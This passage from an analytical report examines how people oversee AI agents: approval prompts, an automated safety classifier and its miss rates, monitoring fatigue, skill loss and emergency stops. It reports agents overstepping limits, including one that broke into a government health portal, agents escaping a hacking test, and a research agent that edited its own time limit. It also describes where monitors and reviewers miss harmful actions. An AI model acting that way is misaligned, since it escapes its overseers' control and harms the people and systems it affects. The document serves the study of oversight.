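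With the invented figures from the cost rule, reviewing every order breaks even when the reviewer catches 15.4% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 13.6% costs the firm 0.09 euros per order, and one who catches 5% costs it 0.52 euros. The losses would be somewhat smaller in practice, because a person who approves orders without reading them also blocks fewer good orders and spends less time on each.

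### Approval in everyday work

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code isn't by itself evidence of fatigue. OpenAI reports that a similar automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it in internal use. The reviewer may approve that many because most of them are harmless, and people may approve most prompts for the same reason.

Many users find ways to avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. 62% had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files,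 of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt carefully wouldn't have helped.

Experience may also make reviewers more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. The submissions hardly changed in size, and approval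 of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved, which could also explain the drop in comments.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show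 why knowing of such problems goes with less review, but the results suggest that warning people about the risks is unlikely to be enough.

Effort doesn't guarantee sound judgement either. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely, so a manager can't tell from a reviewer's confidence which approvals were sound.

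### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, first allows actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. A language model checks the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the model to allow an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the model directly. After a block, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

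In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few overstepping cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" a code submission, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the submission's history. The user knows what she meant by such a request, so the classifier is weakest where a human has information that it lacks.

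Anthropic conceded in the same account that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Later tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, led to changes that cut the miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't check file edits.

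The company also compared the two methods in real use. It had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only sessions from users who allow it to analyse their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those approved manually contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

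Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so their rates of serious harm can't be read as rates for all sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish how often its safety systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would rank as the more harmful mode instead of manual. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different things. Many users have standing rules, so some commands in sessions that count as manually approved may have run without anyone looking at them.

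Both companies have nevertheless moved away from approving each action. OpenAI says that Codex sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for subscribers to its individual and team plans. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Given its own experiment, this advice makes sense only if people review a few important changes much better than the testers reviewed a stream of prompts.

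### What approval costs

Participants in Ting Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each approval. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 with a full record of what the agent had done. At those speeds, approving 2,000 orders a month would take roughly four to 21 hours of staff time. For an employee who costs 40 euros an hour, that is 0.09 to 0.43 euros per order, below the 0.50 euros assumed in the cost rule.

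However, placing an order takes many actions. If the purchasing agent needs ten, such as asking for quotations and booking the delivery, approving every action would take 44 to 214 hours a month, and the upper figure is more than a full-time job. Neither figure includes the time orders spend waiting for approval or the interruptions to other work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions, though the teams that adopted it may already have differed from others.

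Human oversight can be the largest running cost of an agent even when people check only some of its work. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for a bank's customer-service agent, oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the costs that vary with use, while running the model makes up 20 to 25%. These figures come from a consultancy and don't describe approval of every action. For an agent that helps new customers open accounts, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. Reviewing all of them would take five to ten times as much work.

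Delegating can also save people time even when supervising the agents is a strain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

### Who answers for an approved action

A defender of approval might accept all this and still want a human to sign. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the human rarely intervenes, as long as a bank can explain what risk it controls. A signature identifies someone who could have refused, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. Some people may also be more careful if they know they might have to explain a decision.

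But the person who approves each action is often not the principal. In a firm, the principal is the company, and the approver may be a junior buyer who had no say in which agent to use or how many requests she receives. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system as a whole fails.

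Suppose the buyer approves a payment to a fraudster as her eightieth request of the day. Her employer may blame her for the loss because she approved it. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If most people would have approved the payment too, disciplining her won't prevent the next fraud, and the firm that set up the process bears more of the responsibility. It is reasonable to hold an approver responsible only if she had the time and information to judge the request and could refuse it without being punished for the delay.

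In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green also argued that a rule requiring human oversight can legitimise a tool without providing a real check on it. The promise of a human check can then take the place of evidence that the tool works. A firm could make the same mistake by giving its AI purchasing agent access to the bank account because a buyer approves every payment, without testing how many bad payments she stops.

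Despite these objections, the principal is still responsible for the outcome, but that responsibility doesn't require approving every action. A company is responsible for what its employees do, yet it doesn't approve each of their actions in advance. Being responsible for an agent requires the principal to decide what it may do, find out what it has done and repair any damage. Approving actions is one way to meet part of that duty, but it works poorly when the approver doesn't read what they are approving.

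### Asking less often and with better information

People who defend approval can reply that fatigue is a reason to improve approval requests. A principal could approve fewer and larger units of work, such as plans, and receive better information about each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an early tool built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. The tool sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a human.

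Asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful. In a second group, Ting Yan let participants set a rule for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They could always allow it, never allow it, or have the assistant ask. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Perhaps they assumed that a request that had passed their own rules was acceptable. However, not all participants were randomly assigned to their groups, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of cutting 500 requests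 a day to five.

Some evidence supports having users approve larger units of work. Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they read them. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Users also can't tell from a plan what the agent will do if planted instructions mislead it halfway through. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested confirmation at chosen points within a task on 48 people, who preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. The second study also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, a buyer who refuses an order from an unsuitable supplier may soon be asked to approve a slightly smaller order from the same supplier.

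Giving people better information is the best-supported way to improve their approval decisions. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval screen. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth version combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. They also approved fewer safe requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for the ordinary prompt, and the median decision took twice as long.

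Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, as its 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. Where a violation depended on several earlier steps, the log and the summary did equally badly, and people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. Because half of all requests were unsafe, the experiment can't show whether people would keep reading the summaries after a hundred harmless requests.

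The summary depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block actions by itself, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%. Software that can describe a harmful consequence to a human can often block the action that would cause it. The human is still needed when the software can't determine whether the principal would accept the consequence.

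In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. A purchasing agent that worked this way would ask before paying into a new bank account, or when it couldn't tell whether "the usual supplier" meant the cheaper one. It would place the other orders without approval.

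## Watching the agent and stepping in

A principal who doesn't want to approve every order can let the purchasing agent act, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. This is still continuous control, because a human follows the work throughout, but the agent no longer waits for approval. Engineers studied this arrangement long before AI agents existed and call it supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as a human starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Its examples include power plants, aircraft and military command systems.

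### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop behind that report, divided the supervisor's job into five steps. According to *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, these are planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The manager of a purchasing agent plans by deciding what the agent should buy and which goals come first, and teaches by writing the mandate. She then monitors the orders, intervenes if one looks wrong, and uses what she learned to revise the mandate.

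A version of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing the problem before intervening, which can be the slowest part. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* explains that an operator has to estimate the state of the system before she can decide whether it needs her help. For example, a manager who sees an unusually large order for bolts must find out whether the agent misread the stock level or a customer doubled an order.

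Supervisors can also learn by deliberately not intervening. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives an automated warning that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare ready but lets the pump run to see how long it lasts, so she can judge how far to trust the next warning.

Users influence coding agents mainly through planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. By the model's estimate, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

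Aviation researchers distinguish between management by consent, in which an automated system proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. A manager who approves every order is managing by consent, which puts her in the loop. If she watches and interrupts instead, she is managing by exception, which puts her on the loop. A capable agent can work under either arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a decision for developers and need not follow from its capability.

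In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that the power to object is useful only if the supervisor understands the system, sees what it is doing, can control it, and intervenes in time. They give the example of an agent that Sakana AI built to automate scientific research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the results would have missed this, and a pause button wouldn't have helped them.

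Passi and Singh did their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. The researchers there run each task under fixed conditions and study the output and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. This works because a failed test does no damage, whereas a purchasing manager who reads the log in the evening may find that the agent has already spent the money.

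### Why people are bad at watching

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and report its occasional double steps. Over two hours, they missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on this research to argue that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that machines have to do the basic job of monitoring for rare faults because people cannot.

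A person supervising a good purchasing agent would rarely see a problem. If two of its 2,000 monthly orders were fraudulent, someone who watched all day would see one about every ten working days. At 40 euros an hour, a full-time watcher would cost about 6,700 euros a month, or 3.36 euros per order, far more than the 0.50 euros assumed for reviewing an order. Watching therefore saves money only if the person does other work at the same time or watches several agents, and both leave less attention for each order.

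Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants in which an operator must take over when automation fails. One irony she describes is that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Operators also lose the practice they need for those tasks. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, experienced operators may perform like beginners, and they have to take over just when the process is behaving unusually.

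A person who steps in also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in without warning can't prepare this way. Keeping a log is unlikely to solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. A purchasing agent could do this by finding a replacement whenever a supplier delivers late. Production would continue, and the manager might not notice how unreliable her suppliers had become until there were no replacements left.

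Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a firm often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer uses more information and works faster, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. The objection applies less to a purchasing agent when the manager has information that the agent lacks.

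Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning and examples, but later experiments supported much of her account. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a simulated navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. The system then failed, and participants who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions without it than those who had worked manually. They had noticed the relevant information but understood the situation less well. Performance suffered less at intermediate levels of automation, where people had still made part of the decision themselves.

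*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites this experiment to explain why people who only monitor notice failures later and need time to work out what has happened before they can act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. AI agents select actions and carry them out, so the people supervising them are at greater risk of this harm.

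These experiments used older kinds of automation, and supervisors of AI agents have some advantages. A principal can usually pause a purchasing agent and read a written record of its work, while a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to work out what is wrong. A slow takeover may therefore only delay the task. But pausing can't help with an error that nobody notices. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to spot.

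### How people supervise coding agents in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the best-known evidence on how people supervise AI agents, found that people use full auto-approval more often and also interrupt more often as they gain experience with Claude Code. Full auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops), and more experienced users in about 9%.

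Anthropic also sampled individual tool calls, such as a command to edit a file, from agents that other companies had built on its models. A human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may give agents more of the complex work.

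The actual level of human involvement was probably lower. Anthropic's researchers found that the AI model classifying the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so they treat the figures as upper limits. But a human might have reviewed the finished work later, outside Anthropic's data.

Claude Code also paused to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. The study lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, as classified by an AI model:

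| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
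| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Pauses like these spare the human from watching for when the agent needs help. They are most useful when the agent knows it is uncertain. The purchasing agent might ask which of two suppliers the manager prefers, but it would have no reason to ask about a forged invoice it believed was genuine. The pauses therefore can't replace a check that works when the agent is confidently wrong. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

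### Whether experienced users supervise more actively

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The company concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. A change of strategy is a plausible explanation, but others fit the same figures.

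The first is that interruptions have replaced refusals. A new user can stop an action by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose she interrupts in 5% of turns, answers two permission requests per turn, and refuses 3% of them, the rate Anthropic later reported. She would refuse at least one action in about 6% of turns, in addition to her interruptions. If she later turned off permission requests and interrupted in 9% of turns, her interruption rate would have risen, but she would probably be overruling the agent less often.

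Experienced users may also interrupt more turns because their agents do more in each one. In Anthropic's June study, a prompt led to about five actions when the AI model rated the user a novice at the task, and 12 when it rated the user an expert. If these users interrupted at the rates in the February study, novices would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experts 0.75 times. The experts would interrupt more turns without watching more closely.

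This comparison is rough because someone can be an expert at a task but new to Claude Code, and because experts do different kinds of work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, the number of actions rose by only about 9% with each of the four steps from novice to expert, or about 41% in total. If experienced users' turns were longer by only that much, they would interrupt about 1.3 times per 100 actions, more often than novices. Longer turns could therefore explain all of the increase or only about half of it.

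The study acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before its publication in February had averaged about five a day.

Only 32% of interruptions were to provide missing context or a correction, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. The study doesn't break down these reasons by user experience, so the extra interruptions could come from more careful supervision or from impatience.

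People can intervene often without thinking about the agent's work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described prompting an agent, approving its actions and repeatedly asking it to fix a problem while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. Some deliberately reduced their oversight when little was at stake. One ruled out using the AI's output directly for high-priority work.

More detailed measures would help distinguish between these explanations. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often users intervene, how many steps they take compared with the agent, and whether they hand control back. These measures would distinguish a user who corrects one step from one who abandons the agent, which Anthropic's interruption rate would not. To test whether users supervise well, researchers would also have to know how many of the agent's errors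 those users caught. The February study doesn't measure this, so it shows that experienced users still intervene but not that they do so at the right moments.

### What later data show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides independent figures from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. This rate stayed stable during the eight months of the study, even though developers as a group delegated more. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

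This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding, because Baumann and colleagues did not compare users by experience. New users may have joined during the study and kept the average down. The participants were also early adopters willing to make their sessions public, so they may have behaved differently from other developers.

Users made most of their corrections after the agent had finished a turn. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or about half if interruptions are included. Since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, a developer could often wait for the agent to finish and then correct it. This is more like reviewing small pieces of work than watching continuously, and it works well only when errors are easy to reverse. A payment, for example, may be hard to recover however short the turn.

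Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when both contributed. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner can raise false alarms. Still, the figures are a reason not to judge how well people oversee an agent by how often they intervene.

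Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They call this surprising, because Anthropic had found that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. The two groups may have counted questions differently, and their users and tasks differed. Until someone explains the gap, a firm should test how often its own agent asks for help before relying on it to do so.

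Figures on the longest turns are also easy to misread. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code data from the company's customers, reports that humans were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of the shortest nine-tenths of turns. But Jellyfish counts a turn as over when the user does something, so a turn can become very long only if the user stays out of it. Some long turns also consisted mostly of waiting. In one, an agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated software process to finish.

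### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

People who use agents to avoid doing a task may gradually lose the knowledge they need to supervise the agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, notice unusual actions and foresee their consequences. This takes attention and knowledge of the task, but people who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it. As the agent improves, they get even less practice and become less prepared for a rare failure.

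Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. AI companies use people's feedback to improve their systems. If tired overseers approve confident summaries and simplified plans without checking them, a company may treat those approvals as signs of success and train its agents to produce more summaries and plans like these. Later overseers would then find errors harder to notice. The authors present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't report observing it in a deployed agent.

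Mitchell and colleagues describe their work as a position paper, and its conclusions go further than the evidence they cite. Decades of research support the claim that people monitor automation poorly, and some evidence suggests that using AI can weaken people's skills. The claim that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them is mostly an inference from these two bodies of research. None of the findings they describe comes from measuring the same people's ability to catch an agent's errors before and after months of use.

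Other work makes the inference plausible. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied cancer specialists who used AI for a year and concluded that early gains in their work hid a gradual loss of expertise. Passi is an author of both papers, so they aren't entirely independent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant said "my coding skills are getting rusty", but people may misjudge their own abilities. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of essay writing that found reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model. They call this initial evidence, and the study didn't measure how well people oversee agents.

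Anthropic's June study gives a rough idea of how much a loss of skill could matter. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still achieved a success that could be verified by evidence such as passing tests. Novices also gave up on 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement on these and other measures came between the novice and intermediate levels, so an expert who lost a little skill might still supervise about as well. The greater risk may be to beginners who use agents from the start and never learn the task. These figures compare different people and measure success at the task, so they don't show what would happen to someone whose skills declined.

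Firms may knowingly accept workers' loss of skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, weighing higher output now against lower skill later. In the model, even a decision-maker who fully anticipates the loss may adopt the tool, so warning managers about it won't necessarily change their decision.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must follow as they happen. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. Not every lost skill matters for oversight, however. A buyer who forgets how to fill in the order form can still supervise a purchasing agent, but one who no longer knows what bolts should cost may miss an inflated quote.

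Mitchell and colleagues make proposals for both the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could have overseers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that people can review them together. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding people for how much work they approve, and choose overseers who don't benefit from approving it.

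Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether the overseer catches them. This would test the overseer directly and provide something to find during long periods without real faults. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A firm could reduce this risk by telling staff about the tests and revealing each planted error afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure can become less useful once people try to score well on it.

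Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether their proposals improve the oversight of agents, and they call for research on this. Regular practice is one of the easiest proposals to try. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A buyer could place all the orders herself for one day a month. That would be about 95 orders at the purchasing agent's usual rate, enough to keep her familiar with prices and suppliers and to give the firm a sample of human decisions to compare with the agent's.

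## Intervening only in emergencies

People approve requests carelessly when an agent asks too often, and they stop paying attention when they only watch. A principal could respond by no longer reviewing requests or monitoring the agent, and intervening only when something is seriously wrong. This saves a great deal of attention, but the few remaining interventions have to succeed.

### What counts as an emergency

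The person on call has to decide within minutes, and with incomplete information, whether something is an emergency. A usable definition is a situation in which the principal expects large, hard-to-undo harm before the next scheduled review. Suppose a buyer reads the purchasing agent's log every morning at nine. If she suspects that a 5,000-euro payment due to leave at midnight is going to a fraudster, that is an emergency. An order for ten times too many bolts isn't one if the supplier accepts cancellations until the following evening, because she can cancel it after her morning review.

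What counts as an emergency therefore depends on how often the principal reviews the agent's work. If the buyer read the log only once a month, the bolts would be an emergency too. A principal who reviews less often has to be ready to step in at short notice more often.

"Expects" needs a threshold, because halting the agent also costs money. By the cost rule, a stop that prevents the whole harm is worthwhile if the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping. If halting all purchasing overnight costs 500 euros, the buyer should halt the agent once she puts the chance of a fraudulent 5,000-euro payment above 10%. If she can hold back just that payment and phone the supplier, at a cost of 5 euros, a chance above 0.1% is enough.

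### The case for leaving the agent alone

The argument for intervening only in emergencies assumes that routine overrides do more harm than good, that people can recognise an emergency, that someone will learn of it in time, and that their attempt to stop the agent will work.

The evidence on routine overrides supports the argument only in part. The evidence from bail judges and Anthropic's testers suggests that routine checks often do little good, but in the cost-rule example, reviewing only the riskiest orders was still worthwhile. The premise is therefore plausible when people review everything, but false when they review a few well-chosen cases. A firm that intervened only in emergencies would also give up the routine check on new bank details, which could stop a fraudulent payment before it became an emergency.

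### Who raises the alarm

Legislatures also delegate work to agencies they can't watch all the time. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to oversee them. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor the agencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as centralised, active and direct, but costly. Relying on alarms can be more efficient, so a Congress that seems idle may still be doing its duty.

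In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modelled how much legislators learn from alarms raised by other people, which depends partly on how hard it is to raise one. Someone also has to notice the harm and have a reason to report it. A supplier will complain if the purchasing agent forgets to pay it, but may not if the agent overpays. If a fraudster diverts a payment, the genuine supplier will complain when its invoice is overdue, perhaps a month after the money has gone.

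In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody raised an alarm. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

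OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it e-mailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

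Reading a non-public file cannot be undone, so anyone watching that morning would have had good reason to stop the agent. But neither the company that ran the agent nor the agency it broke into noticed. The breach was eventually found through a search of old records, which McCubbins and Schwartz would call a police patrol. Staff were then slower to see the notice because it went to an inbox they checked once a day.

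The victim of an agent's actions can sometimes detect the emergency. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Few of a purchasing agent's suppliers are likely to have comparable defences.

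### Recognising an emergency

An alarm that sounds in time doesn't help if people misread it. Perez cites a 2014 accident at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, where alarms warned of high pressure. The operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

People are more likely to dismiss an alarm if most alarms are false. Suppose two of the purchasing agent's 2,000 monthly orders are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of frauds but also flags 1% of the good orders. It will raise about 22 alarms a month, and only one in twelve will be real. If the firm halts all purchasing at each alarm, it spends about 10,900 euros a month to prevent 9,000 euros of losses. Holding back only the flagged payments would cost about 109 euros. The firm can tolerate many false alarms if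 its response to each one is cheap and limited to the flagged payment.

Some harm builds up too gradually to count as an emergency. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts a 1% higher price with each order for bolts, and an alarm goes off if a price rises more than 5% above the previous one. After 20 orders the firm pays 22% more, but the alarm has never sounded. Dependence on a single supplier grows in the same way, through orders that are each within the limit. The supplier benefits, so it has no reason to complain. The harm expected before the next review also stays small, so it never meets the definition of an emergency, however large the total becomes.

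Perez considers this gradual drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it crosses a line, more common in realistic tests than resistance to shutdown. He cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Software can therefore watch for a pattern across many steps, but its designers have to know which pattern matters. Someone who compares this month's bolt prices with last year's may find one the designers didn't think of, so a firm that drops routine approval still needs these scheduled reviews.

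### What a stop consists of

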